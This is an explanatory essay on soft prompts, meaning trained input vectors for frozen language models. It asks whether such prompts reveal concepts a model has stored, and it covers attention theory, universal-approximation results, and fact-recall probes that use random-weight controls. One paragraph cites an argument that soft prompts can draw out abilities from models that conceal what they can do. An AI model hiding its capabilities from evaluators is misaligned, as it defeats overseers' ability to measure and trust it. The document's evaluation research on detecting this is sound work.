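# What learned soft prompts show about the concepts a model has stored

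## What a soft prompt is and what people infer from one

A soft prompt is a short list of vectors (rows of numbers) that makes a language model behave in a chosen way when added to the model's input. An optimisation procedure, gradient descent, finds the numbers and leaves the model itself unchanged. Engineers use soft prompts to adapt one large model to many jobs using few resources. Researchers also use them to probe what a model has learned. In much of this work, they infer that a vector which reliably brings out some behaviour is the model's own representation of that behaviour, which is easy to infer but hard to justify.

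### Training the input and leaving the model alone

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token's embedding is its row in a large table of numbers. In T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, each row holds 4,096 numbers. After looking up the embeddings, the network works only with them and not with the tokens. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position take in information from other positions. At the end, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The weights are the numbers that determine how the layers combine their inputs. They stay fixed in ordinary use after training, so a user who wants different behaviour has to supply a different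 input.

Nothing in this arrangement forces the rows to come from the table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, took advantage of that. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, and whoever writes it must pick from the vocabulary. A soft prompt consists of free vectors with the same length as an embedding and no token attached. Prompt tuning, the method Lester and colleagues proposed for finding them, repeats a simple loop:

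1. Put a few new vectors in front of the embeddings of an example input. They can start as random numbers or as copies of real words' embeddings.
2. Run the model on the whole sequence.
3. Compare the output with the wanted answer and express the error as a single number, the loss. Usually this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so it is zero at certainty and grows as the probability shrinks.
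4. Work backwards through the network to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of the new vectors. That set of responses is the gradient. Shift the vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leave every weight alone, and take the next example.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the objective compactly. In plain notation it is:

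p* = the p that minimises the average, over examples (x, y), of loss( M(p + x), y )

M is the model, x an input, y the wanted output, and p + x means the prompt vectors followed by the embeddings of x. Training changes only p. If p is restricted to rows of the embedding table, the same formula describes the search for the best hard prompt, so hard prompts are a very small subset of soft prompts. The restriction makes the search much harder, because gradient descent can adjust a free vector gradually but can't move gradually from one word to another. Khashabi and colleagues note that different random starts give different soft prompts for the same task.

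The method works well on large models. Lester and colleagues trained prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tests, and compared them with retraining all of the model's weights. The prompts did worse on small models but matched full retraining on the model with 11 billion parameters, where even a single vector gave strong results. A five-vector prompt for that model contains 20,480 numbers.

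### A vocabulary of three words

A toy example shows what training does to a prompt vector and why the result can be hard to read. The vocabulary has three words, each embedded as a point in the plane: "salt" at (2, 0), "moon" at (0, 2) and "briefly" at (−1, −1). A fixed model takes one prompt vector (a, b) before each question and gives a short answer with probability σ(8ab − 4), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For "salt" and "moon", ab = 0, so the probability is about 2%. For "briefly", ab = 1, so the probability is about 98%.

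Suppose we train a soft prompt for short answers, starting from (0.8, 0.2), where the probability is 6%. Because the behaviour depends on the product of a and b, the gradient moves each coordinate in proportion to the other, so b at first rises four times as fast as a. If we take small steps and stop when the probability reaches 98%, the vector ends at about (1.16, 0.86). That point is almost exactly on the line between "salt" and "moon", at a distance of 1.20 from "salt" and 1.63 from "moon". Its distance from "briefly" is 2.85.

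So the nearest word is "salt", which has no effect on the length of an answer, and the only word with the same effect as the trained vector is the farthest away. If training starts from (0.2, 0.8) instead, it ends at (0.86, 1.16), where the behaviour is identical but the nearest word is "moon". The nearest word only shows where the vector lies relative to the entries in the embedding table. To say what the vector means in a sense that would explain the behaviour, we need to know what the network computes from it and which other inputs lead to the same computation.

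The mismatch in this contrived toy example also occurs in real models, where embeddings have thousands of coordinates and words with related uses tend to be near one another. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a small experiment with trained ten-vector prompts that made a frozen two-billion-parameter model add or multiply numbers with no written instruction. The prompts gave exactly the right answer on 86% to 100% of held-out problems. Yet all forty vectors, from both the addition and the multiplication prompts, had the same nearest token, a rare glyph from musical notation, so the nearest token could not show which operation a prompt produced.

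*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a case closer to the toy example. A four-vector prompt, trained to imitate the effect of the instruction "Be concise.", closed 97% of the gap between the model's output probabilities with and without the instruction. The gap here is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The words nearest to the prompt's vectors included "London" and unrelated words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so none of these words was near in any useful sense.

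*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect this. First, token embeddings are sparse in a very large space, so the one closest to a learned vector is usually far away, and replacing the vector with it loses much of what training found. Second, the model was itself trained only on inputs located at token embeddings, so its behaviour may change abruptly in the space between them.

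### Why people probe models this way

Researchers use such vectors anyway, partly because they can reach abilities that typed instructions miss. An evaluator who tries to bring out an ability by typing instructions, and fails, has learned little, since some other wording might have worked. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, argues that gradient descent does much better because it traces the error back through the network to the input, and can find inputs that nobody would think to type and no keyboard could produce. Nordby extends the argument to models that conceal what they can do, reasoning that if gradient descent could train a network, the network cannot hide its workings from gradient descent. Even if the search can reach an ability in principle, it can stall in practice, and Nordby grants that the training settings and the path taken affect the quality of the resulting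 prompt.

The other attraction of a soft prompt is that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. LoRA, the usual lightweight alternative, adds small trained corrections to the weights, and Nordby objects to using it as a probe because those corrections may add an ability the original model never had. With a soft prompt, it is natural to think that whatever comes out must already have been in the model.

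*Your Model Already Knows* concludes that with models that handle images and text, "the task is not to teach them, but to learn how to ask". In its main experiments, one such model had to find objects in 20 unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and industrial scans, with ten labelled images of each kind to learn from. Prompts of one to three vectors, 7,168 numbers on average, raised the detection score from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100. The best LoRA version also scored 14.2, with 174.6 million trained numbers. The small size of the prompts favours the paper's conclusion. On dental images, the prompts scored zero. The model may have lacked the relevant knowledge, but LoRA barely did better, so ten images may have been too few.

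A soft prompt's vectors can carry information of their own, so unchanged weights don't prove that the model already had the concept. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results) and trained a soft prompt to give the earlier model the later one's skill. In 22 of 23 settings, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement. For one 20-billion-parameter model, the prompt had 256 vectors, or 737,280 trained numbers. A LoRA of similar size (814,080 numbers) recovered almost the same share of the gain in mathematics, 95.7% compared with the prompt's 96.1%. If the LoRA could have taught the model something, it is hard to see why the prompt could not. Patel and colleagues consider soft prompts closer to constrained retraining than to clever prompting,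 which seems right for prompts of this size.

### The hopeful early reading

Lester and colleagues found that the five words nearest to a trained vector were often closely related, such as several forms of "technology", or "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space had no such neighbours, so they took these groups as a sign that the prompts were learning something word-like. Some vectors started as the embeddings of a task's answer labels, and those labels were often still among the nearest neighbours after training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions of which about a fifth concern nature and science, words such as "science" and "engineering" often appeared among the neighbours. But the researchers reported that whole prompts, read in order, made little sense to them.

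Some of this evidence now looks weaker. In the standard set-up of Lester and colleagues, every vector began at an answer label or a common word. A vector that is still nearest to its starting word will have related words around it whether or not it has learned anything word-like. Ruling this out would have required comparing the trained vectors with the starting words instead of with random vectors. Zhang and colleagues later found that, across prompts for six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting token after training, even though in five of the models they had moved far from it, to a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34. When a vector's nearest word is still its starting word, that may show little more than where the vector began.

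Two of the early observations survive this objection. Answer labels also appeared near vectors that had started from random numbers, and the science words on BoolQ are hard to attribute to the starting point. But the labels are the words the model has to output, and "science" is the topic of some of the questions. Neither describes the task, which is to read a passage and decide whether something is true. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues later found, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from those of natural language, and warned that comparing soft prompts directly with words may be misleading.

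### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a soft prompt has found a concept in a model may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the vectors are a *working input*, meaning that they reliably produce the target behaviour. A stronger claim is that the behaviour draws on *stored content*, meaning information or skill the model had before anyone trained the prompt. The strongest is that the vectors correspond to a *named concept*, meaning a representation that the model uses in general, that matches a human word, and that explains why the input works.

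An experiment in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) shows that a vector can work as an input without naming a concept the model has stored. Researchers generated sequences of random words and trained one input vector per sequence to make a frozen Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, write the sequence out. The model did so accurately for sequences of up to 792 tokens. Because the word order was random, the model had never learned it, so the sequence must have come in with the vector, although the model contributed its vocabulary and its general machinery for producing text. There is also no concept that the vector could name. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) points out that, in this line of work, vectors trained for the same text from different random starts often end up far apart, which is not how one would expect a model's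 own word for something to behave.

To show that a soft prompt works, a researcher has to test it on examples outside its training set, compare the result with the same model without the prompt, and repeat the training. *Your Model Already Knows* reports three runs on pictures of lacrosse matches, using the same recipe with different random seeds. They scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2, while the model scored 14.2 without a soft prompt, so the first run alone would have made the recipe look successful.

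To show that a model has stored some content, a researcher needs to repeat the same search on a control model known to lack that content. If the search succeeds there too, the vectors, or the examples used to train them, can supply what the original model seemed to be recalling. This is a practical worry because *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts can be very effective even on networks with no training at all.

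Evidence that a soft prompt represents a named concept has to connect its vectors to a word and to the model's ordinary use of that word. A description of the vectors should have the same effect as the vectors when typed in as a hard prompt. Separate training runs should lead to the same description, and the model's internal activity should resemble its activity when it processes the word in normal text. *Concept Tokens* (2026), which trains a single input vector from definitions of a concept, only suggests that the vector may indirectly activate the relevant internal features. Typed-in descriptions have so far performed much worse than the vectors they describe. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to describe soft prompts in words, and its descriptions kept 32% of the original prompts' performance on average.

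The behaviour produced by Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompt is easy to describe, even though the vectors behind it are not. With the prompt in place, the model questioned and checked its steps instead of moving straight from one result to the next, writing "But" and "Check" more often and "Thus" less. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap in output probabilities between the model before reinforcement learning and the model after it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the prompt with a written instruction to question each intermediate result before going on, the instruction closed 2.1% of the gap. A longer version, which also asked for a second method and for edge cases, closed 1.6%. They conclude that words cannot express what the prompt learned, but they tested only two phrasings, and a better one may exist.

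## What theory says a soft prompt can make a fixed network do

Two sets of mathematical results about soft prompts seem to contradict each other, but both hold because they apply to different networks and different kinds of input. In one set, a prompt mostly selects among things the network already computes. The other shows that the right prompt can make even an untrained network with random weights approximate almost any smooth function. A working soft prompt would be good evidence of stored content if only the first set were true, but since both are, its implications depend on the network and the kind of input.

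### What one extra vector does to attention

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out what a trained vector does inside a single attention layer. They studied prefix-tuning, a stronger relative of prompt tuning that puts trained vectors in front of the input to every layer, not just the first. Any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a soft prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

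An attention layer uses three fixed matrices. Take the position whose output we want, and call its vector x. The layer multiplies x by the query matrix W_Q and multiplies the vector x_j at each position j by the key matrix W_K. The dot product of the two results, up to a constant, is the score s_j. The layer then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

A_j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_r) over all positions r)

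Its output t is the weighted average of the vectors W_V·x_j, where W_V is the value matrix.

Now put one trained vector p in front of the text. It gets a score s_p of its own, and its share of the attention is:

a = exp(s_p) / (exp(s_p) + sum of exp(s_r) over all positions r)

The other scores haven't changed. Only the denominator has grown, so every old weight shrinks by the same factor, from A_j to (1 − a)·A_j. Adding up the weighted vectors gives the new output:

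t′ = (1 − a)·t + a·W_V·p

Suppose a word attends to three other words with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1. A prefix vector with an exponentiated score of 10 takes half of the attention and leaves the three words with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much attention as the second and six times as much as the third. The output has moved halfway toward W_V·p. The text affects how far the output moves, because a depends on x and on the other scores, but not the point it moves toward. Retraining the weights doesn't have this restriction because it can change W_Q and W_K, and therefore which words the layer attends to. In the first layer of Meta's LLaMA, Petrov and colleagues found the pattern that the formula predicts.

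They built small transformers to test how much the restriction limits a prefix. One had a single layer with a single head (a head is one copy of the attention operation, and most layers run several side by side). It learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences entirely right. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training a one-vector prefix gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could make it start with the largest.

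Another model was trained on four kinds of answer: the digits in ascending order, the digits in descending order, each digit plus one, and each digit plus two. The input didn't indicate which was wanted, so the model produced each about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector per task raised accuracy to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel and that the prefix shifts the output toward one of them.

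Prefixes could also combine skills. With a 12-vector prefix, a deeper model reached 93% accuracy at sorting the digits and adding one to each, a combination absent from the model's training. But it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred in the sequence. A LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters reached 92% on that counting task, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few parameters.

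These models are tiny, and the conclusions drawn from them have become more cautious. In October 2023 Petrov and colleagues wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but in the version published in 2024 they changed "cannot" to "may not be able to".

Depth is one reason to be cautious about these limits, because the first layer shifts the vectors that reach the second and so changes the second layer's attention scores. For two attention layers with nothing between them, Petrov and colleagues show that the score between two positions gains one term that depends on the first position's content and another that depends on the second's. A prefix could therefore make the second layer favour numbers over other words, for example, but could not give it a new rule about which pairs of words belong together, because such a rule would have to come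 from the fixed query and key matrices. Real models have dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to them.

Some evidence suggests that the simple picture holds in a large model. The mathematics prompt that Zhang and colleagues trained acted mainly through response tokens attending to it directly, and less by changing how the model read the question. The formula describes this direct attention, although in a deep model the network itself computes what each prompt vector becomes at every layer after the first.

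### Prompts as evidence about a coin

One can reach a similar conclusion without looking inside the network. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues) starts from a network trained to predict sequences from many sources. If training goes well, the network's predictions match those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, which gives each source a probability, updates the probabilities as symbols arrive, and averages the sources' predictions weighted by those probabilities. On this account, a prompt is only more evidence, so it can shift probability among the sources the network was trained on but can't add a new one.

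The experiments use coin flips because the ideal predictions are easy to calculate. Each training sequence came from a coin with its own bias, or probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After n flips with k heads, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads.

Suppose we want this predictor to behave as if it were facing a coin with a known bias of 0.2. We could show it six flips with one head, which brings its prediction to 2/8, or 25%. But six flips leave the bias uncertain, so one more head would move the prediction to 3/9, or 33%, whereas with a known bias it would stay at 20%. After a thousand flips with 200 heads, the prediction would be 20.1%, and the next flip would barely change it. So a prompt made of real tokens exists for this target, but it has to be long.

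Soft prompts can be much shorter. Genewein and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory) on flips of randomly chosen coins. They then tried all 64 possible sequences of six flips as prompts, and none gave ideal predictions for the 0.2 coin. Six trained vectors did in both networks, and they worked almost as well on sequences of 200 flips after training on sequences of 50. This difference is less surprising given that six flips carry only six bits, while six vectors of 128 coordinates contain 768 adjustable numbers.

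The next target was a mixture in which a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. After ten heads in a row, a predictor designed for this mixture assigns almost all its probability to the 0.8 coin, and so puts the chance of another head at about 80%. The predictor trained on random coins puts it at 11/12, or about 92%. No sequence of flips can make this predictor match the one designed for the mixture. It starts from a uniform distribution over all biases, which any set of observations turns into a distribution with a single peak, while the mixture requires two peaks.

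This proof covers only real tokens, because a soft vector isn't a coin flip and so isn't ordinary evidence. In the experiment, though, soft prompts showed the same limit. Six vectors improved the predictions for the mixture but didn't make them ideal, and 25 vectors did no better. Retraining all the weights did make them ideal, as did LoRA on the transformer. The experiment is the best evidence that the Bayesian limits also apply to soft prompts to some extent, but it covered only one target and very small networks.

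The limits also get weaker as the range of training sources grows. Genewein and colleagues show that for an idealised predictor whose training sources include every computable process, a suitable prompt exists for any computable target, although it may have to be very long. They acknowledge that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially new for a frontier model, whose training data nobody can describe as precisely as a set of coins.

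### Coin flips and a network that has learned nothing

Genewein and colleagues then ran the same prompt search on untrained networks with random weights. These networks have no stored sources, so on the Bayesian account a prompt would have nothing to select.

Soft prompts nevertheless made the untrained transformer predict quite well, both for random coins and for the two-coin mixture. Its predictions came close to the ideal over the 50 flips used in training, though a gap remained, and they got worse quickly on longer sequences. No other kind of prompt tested worked on the untrained transformer. Using 25 soft vectors instead of six made no significant difference. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM.

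A small calculation suggests why soft prompts worked so well on the transformer. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over n flips, and its value vectors reduce to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, its output is the fraction of heads. If it also attends equally to two prefix vectors, one with value 1 and one with value 0, its output becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of heads. This is the ideal rule for random coins. Genewein and colleagues don't show that their trained prompts work this way, and a random network would need some luck or steering to spread its attention so evenly. But every transformer can average over its input even before training, and predicting random coins takes little more than an average.

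*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which trained prefixes to make the language model GPT-2 classify examples, reports a contrasting result. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the prefixes did barely better than always answering with the most common label. This was still well above chance, apparently because the prefixes had learned which label was most common. What a prompt can get out of an untrained transformer therefore depends heavily on the task. A prefix can easily make the model favour one answer, but these prefixes did not supply whatever the pretrained model used to tell the examples apart.

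### Networks designed to take orders

The second set of results begins with networks built to be as steerable as possible. Petrov and colleagues give an extreme case in the same 2023 paper that sets out the limits. They choose the weights of a small transformer so that one soft vector determines its answer to every one-token question. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the vector has V coordinates, each encoding the answer to one question as a fraction, and the network only has to look up the right one. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign an answer to each question. One soft vector can specify any of them, whereas a one-token hard prompt offers ten choices.

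Ordinary models also have some of this extra capacity. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied one soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and they had not found them all.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result for functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another, provided the output never changes too fast as the input changes. They rounded all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, then numbered the functions and constructed a transformer that reads the number from its prompt and computes the corresponding function.

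When a network already contains every function, selecting one with a prompt requires as much information as describing it from scratch. With ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs, for example, there are 10^10 functions, so identifying one takes a ten-digit number, and listing its output for each input also takes ten digits. The distinction between bringing out a behaviour the network already has and putting in a new one therefore loses most of its meaning.

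Later proofs use simpler constructions. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix, and bounds the prefix length needed for a given precision. For functions from sequences to sequences, its construction needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses short prompts and eight layers, but replaces one of the transformer's standard internal functions with a specially designed one.

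It may seem odd that the same researchers proved both that a prefix can only add a bias and that a prefix can produce any continuous function. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers, explains that the universal prompts never alter how the input's tokens attend to one another. They work through the attention that the input pays to the prefix. With several prefix vectors, the formula from the single-vector case becomes:

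t′ = (1 − a_1 − … − a_n)·t + a_1·W_V·p_1 + … + a_n·W_V·p_n

Each a_k depends on the input. With one vector, the input determines only how far the output moves toward a fixed point. With many, it also determines which mixture of points the output moves toward, and a large enough set of points can trace almost any curve. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined in 2023, attention was divided among the vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input, so training had produced prefixes that used little of the freedom the formula allows.

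### A prompt for a network of random numbers

All these proofs rely on weights chosen for the purpose, which ordinary training might never produce. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove that objection by using a network with one attention layer, one head, and weights all drawn at random from a bell curve. They prove that, with probability 1, the resulting network has a suitable soft prompt for every function in a broad class. The class consists of functions that satisfy a Hölder condition, which rules out jumps by requiring that when the input moves by a small distance r, the output changes by at most a constant times r^α, for some α between 0 and 1.

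The proof rests on a likeness between attention and an old statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Suppose we know the value y_i of a function at n sample points x_i and want to estimate its value at a new point x. The estimator takes an average of the known values in which nearer points count for more:

estimate = (sum of w_i·y_i) / (sum of w_i), with w_i = exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. If the function is 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, and h is 0.5, then the estimate at x = 0.25 is about 1.54. Attention is also an average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai look for a prompt that makes the two averages agree:

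1. Give each sample point its own prompt vector p_i. A prompt for n points has n vectors.
2. Expand the exponent in w_i. It contains a term in |x|², which is the same for every sample point and cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains, x·x_i/h² − |x_i|²/2h², is a linear function of x.
3. The attention score between x and p_i is also a linear function of x. Making the two functions equal takes one equation for each coordinate of x, plus one for the constant term.
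4. Add one more equation, so that when the layer reads out p_i, the result is y_i.
5. The input x also attends to itself, which the estimator has no place for. Adding a constant β to every prompt vector's score shrinks this unwanted share by a factor of about e^β.

If x has d coordinates, each prompt vector has to satisfy d + 2 linear equations. The vector usually has far more coordinates than that, and random weights make the equations independent with probability 1. When both conditions hold, a solution exists, and Hsu and Lai take the shortest one.

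The finished prompt is a data set in which each vector encodes one sample point and the function's value there. The random network provides a way to compare and average these samples, but it contained no information about the function beforehand.

High accuracy can require a very long prompt. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α + D)), where D is the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary. With α = 1 and inputs on the surface of a sphere, so that D = 2, halving the error takes four times as many prompt vectors. With D = 20 it takes 2,048 times as many. No method that learns from noisy samples can guarantee a much better rate, so the slow improvement isn't specific to prompts. The vectors also get longer as the prompt grows, roughly in proportion to the square root of n on the sphere. That could be a problem in practice,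 because most language models rescale every vector to a standard size before each attention layer. Hsu and Lai leave such rescaling for future work, along with deeper networks and several other standard components.

The experiments used functions on a sphere and networks with 256-coordinate vectors. The constructed prompts matched the statistical estimator almost perfectly. Training the same network's weights without a prompt left the error near 1, regardless of the amount of data. Without a prompt, the single head has only one token to attend to, so it can compute only a linear function plus a constant, whatever its weights.

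### Why text is harder than points on a sphere

The theorem covers only inputs that are a single vector, x. This vector contains all the information the network needs about the question, so the network attends to the prompt differently for different questions. In text, that information is spread over many tokens.

When two passages end in the same word, a one-layer model computes the same scores between that word and the prompt vectors in both passages, so attention at that word divides among the prompt vectors in the same proportions. By the formula, the prompt pulls the two outputs at that word toward the same point. If the task requires these outputs to move directly away from each other, no prompt can achieve it, however many vectors it has. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a complete transformer layer, under some conditions on its weights. They describe data sets of a few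 simple examples that no prompt of any length can make the layer reproduce.

In the later layers of a deeper model, the vector at the last word contains information from the rest of the passage, so two passages no longer look alike there. This is closer to the situation Hsu and Lai study, but the earlier layers must first collect the right information, and in a random network they have not been trained to do so. For some multi-layer networks, Wang and colleagues find conditions under which a prompt can reproduce, at best, data sets in which different inputs always have different outputs. A task with a few labels and thousands of examples does not fit that description, because many examples share a label.

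### Whether gradient descent finds the prompt

Training may not find a soft prompt even when one has been proven to exist. Hsu and Lai also trained soft prompts by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts did slightly better than the constructed ones. When the layers before and after attention were random too, training found no useful prompt, although the constructed prompts still worked. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to the size of the random weights, which made the attention scores too extreme for gradient methods.

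If prefix-tuning fails on a large model, the model may lack a skill that the task needs, but it is equally possible that a good prompt exists and the optimiser failed to find it. Petrov and colleagues suggest that failure probably means a missing skill. That is right in their sorting experiments, because the formula explains the failure and the researchers knew what the model had learned.

### What follows from a prompt that works

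When a trained soft prompt does well on new examples, we cannot tell from theory alone how much the prompt's vectors contribute and how much the language model's network does. At one extreme, the prompt selects one of four answers that the network has already computed. At the other, the prompt contains the data, and the network computes an average, which it could do before any training.

The size of a prompt sometimes limits how much of a behavior the prompt could have supplied. A single vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds at most 8 kilobytes. If one such vector made a model translate ten thousand English words into French, most of the vocabulary would have to come from the model, because 8 kilobytes can't hold ten thousand word pairs. This argument doesn't help with the coins, because the prompt's 768 numbers had more than enough room for the single bias it was meant to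 produce.

How much a soft prompt's success reveals about the network also depends on the task. The prompt itself can store a fixed string, a favoured label or a table of answers, and a single vector can make a model write out a sequence of random words. Sorting digits or counting repeats requires the input tokens to attend to one another in a particular way, which a prompt has much less control over. Success on such a task is therefore better evidence that the network already had the skill, although for deep models this is an extrapolation from toy experiments. Establishing whether the skill came from the network or a particular prompt still requires a control model.

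None of these theorems connects a working vector with a named concept, and Hsu and Lai's construction gives a reason not to expect a connection. In their experiments on the sphere, each prompt vector had 256 coordinates and had to satisfy five equations when only the attention weights were random. That leaves 251 independent directions in which the vector could move any distance without changing the network's output. Most vectors that have the same effect are therefore far apart, and there is no reason for any of them to be close to the word that describes that effect.

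## Fact-recall tests repeated on networks that know no facts

Facts are a good subject for testing whether a soft prompt draws on stored content, because any network with random weights can serve as the control. Such a network has no stored facts, such as where Dante was born. Researchers at Princeton ran this kind of test in 2021 on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They mainly used a version with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the reasoning behind the test applies to models of any size.

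### Filling in the blank

BERT learned by predicting words blanked out of ordinary text. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used that ability to test its recall of facts. Their test, LAMA, treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Each relation has one handwritten template, for example "X was born in ___". A program replaces X with the subject's name, and BERT ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. The test counts a fact as known if BERT ranks the right word first. Later work adopted the largest part of LAMA, which contains 34,039 facts about 41 relations.

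BERT got 31.1% of them right. Always giving each relation's most common answer would have scored 22.0%.

Petroni and colleagues read their score as a lower bound on BERT's knowledge. They had made up the templates themselves, and for some relations another wording worked better, so a wrong answer might only mean that the wording was bad. A right answer seemed to show that BERT had stored the fact. This argument assumes that a wording can fail to bring out a fact but can't supply one. This is nearly true of handwritten templates, since their writers didn't tune them on a list of answers. Even so, Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might answer correctly only because it had learned which names tend to occur together.

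### Five vectors per relation

If the score is a lower bound, a better prompt should raise it. Jiang and colleagues collected paraphrases of the templates and kept those that did best on a separate set of facts. This raised the score to 34.1%. AutoPrompt, which searches for sequences of real tokens and usually finds gibberish, reached 42.2%.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the restriction to real tokens. Their method, OptiPrompt, places five free vectors between the subject's name and the blank. Each vector has 768 coordinates, so a relation gets 3,840 trainable numbers. Gradient descent adjusts them to make the right object more probable on 800 training facts about that relation, none of which appears in LAMA. OptiPrompt scored 47.6%. Starting from the embeddings of the handwritten template's words, in their original positions, raised the score to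 48.6%.

On the two relations that link places with their capitals, the handwritten templates did better than the best version of OptiPrompt, scoring 68.0% against 60.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts bring out capitals well and that gradient descent has trouble finding those prompts.

Overall, though, accuracy had risen by 17.5 percentage points over the handwritten templates. This means BERT knew that many more facts only if the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts. That assumption seems safe, because learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

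### What the training facts give away

Zhong and colleagues checked the assumption with two simple classifiers that involve no language model. The first, the class prior, gives every subject the relation's most common answer in the training facts. It scored 17.3% on LAMA, where one answer dominates some relations. The answer is "French" for 60% of subjects in the native-language relation and "Antarctica" for 72% of subjects in the continent relation.

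The second, naive Bayes, also looks at the words in the subject's name. For a name made up of the words w_1 to w_n, it picks the object o with the highest value of

P(o | relation) × P(o | w_1) × … × P(o | w_n)

where all the probabilities come from counts in the training facts. It scored 24.6%. For the relation "member of", it scored 59.6% where the class prior scored 2.2%, apparently because it had learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. For manufacturers it went from 8.9% to 62.0%, helped by products such as the Chevrolet Impala.

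A soft prompt can easily learn the most common answer. Suppose 60% of the training answers are "French" and the rest are divided evenly among 20 other languages. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 21,000 words has an average loss of 9.95. If the prompt makes it give 60% to "French" and 2% to each of the other languages for every subject, the loss falls to 1.87. This removes about four fifths of the loss without using any information about the person. Soft prompts are also well suited to this because a vector that pulls the output of attention toward a fixed point, as in Petrov and colleagues' formula, can favour the same answer for every subject.

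### The same search on random weights

To see whether OptiPrompt did this in practice, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and repeated the search. On a slightly smaller set of test facts, the prompts got 19.9% right on the random network and 50.8% on the real one. AutoPrompt got nothing right on the random network.

Nearly all the correct answers from the random network were the relation's most common answer. The results for single relations show how differently the same gain can arise (all figures are percentages of facts answered correctly):

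| Relation | Handwritten template, BERT | OptiPrompt, BERT | OptiPrompt, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 |
| Genre | 0.8 | 63.6 | 55.3 |
| Record label | 9.6 | 45.5 | 37.5 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 |
| Shares a border with | 13.7 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Capital | 62.1 | 61.3 | 0.0 |

On questions about continents, a random network with no stored geography scores 72.3% by answering "Antarctica" every time, so BERT's high score with the trained prompt is weak evidence that it had stored the facts. The random network gets none of the questions about borders right, so BERT's improvement on those from 13.7% to 22.2% is much better evidence.

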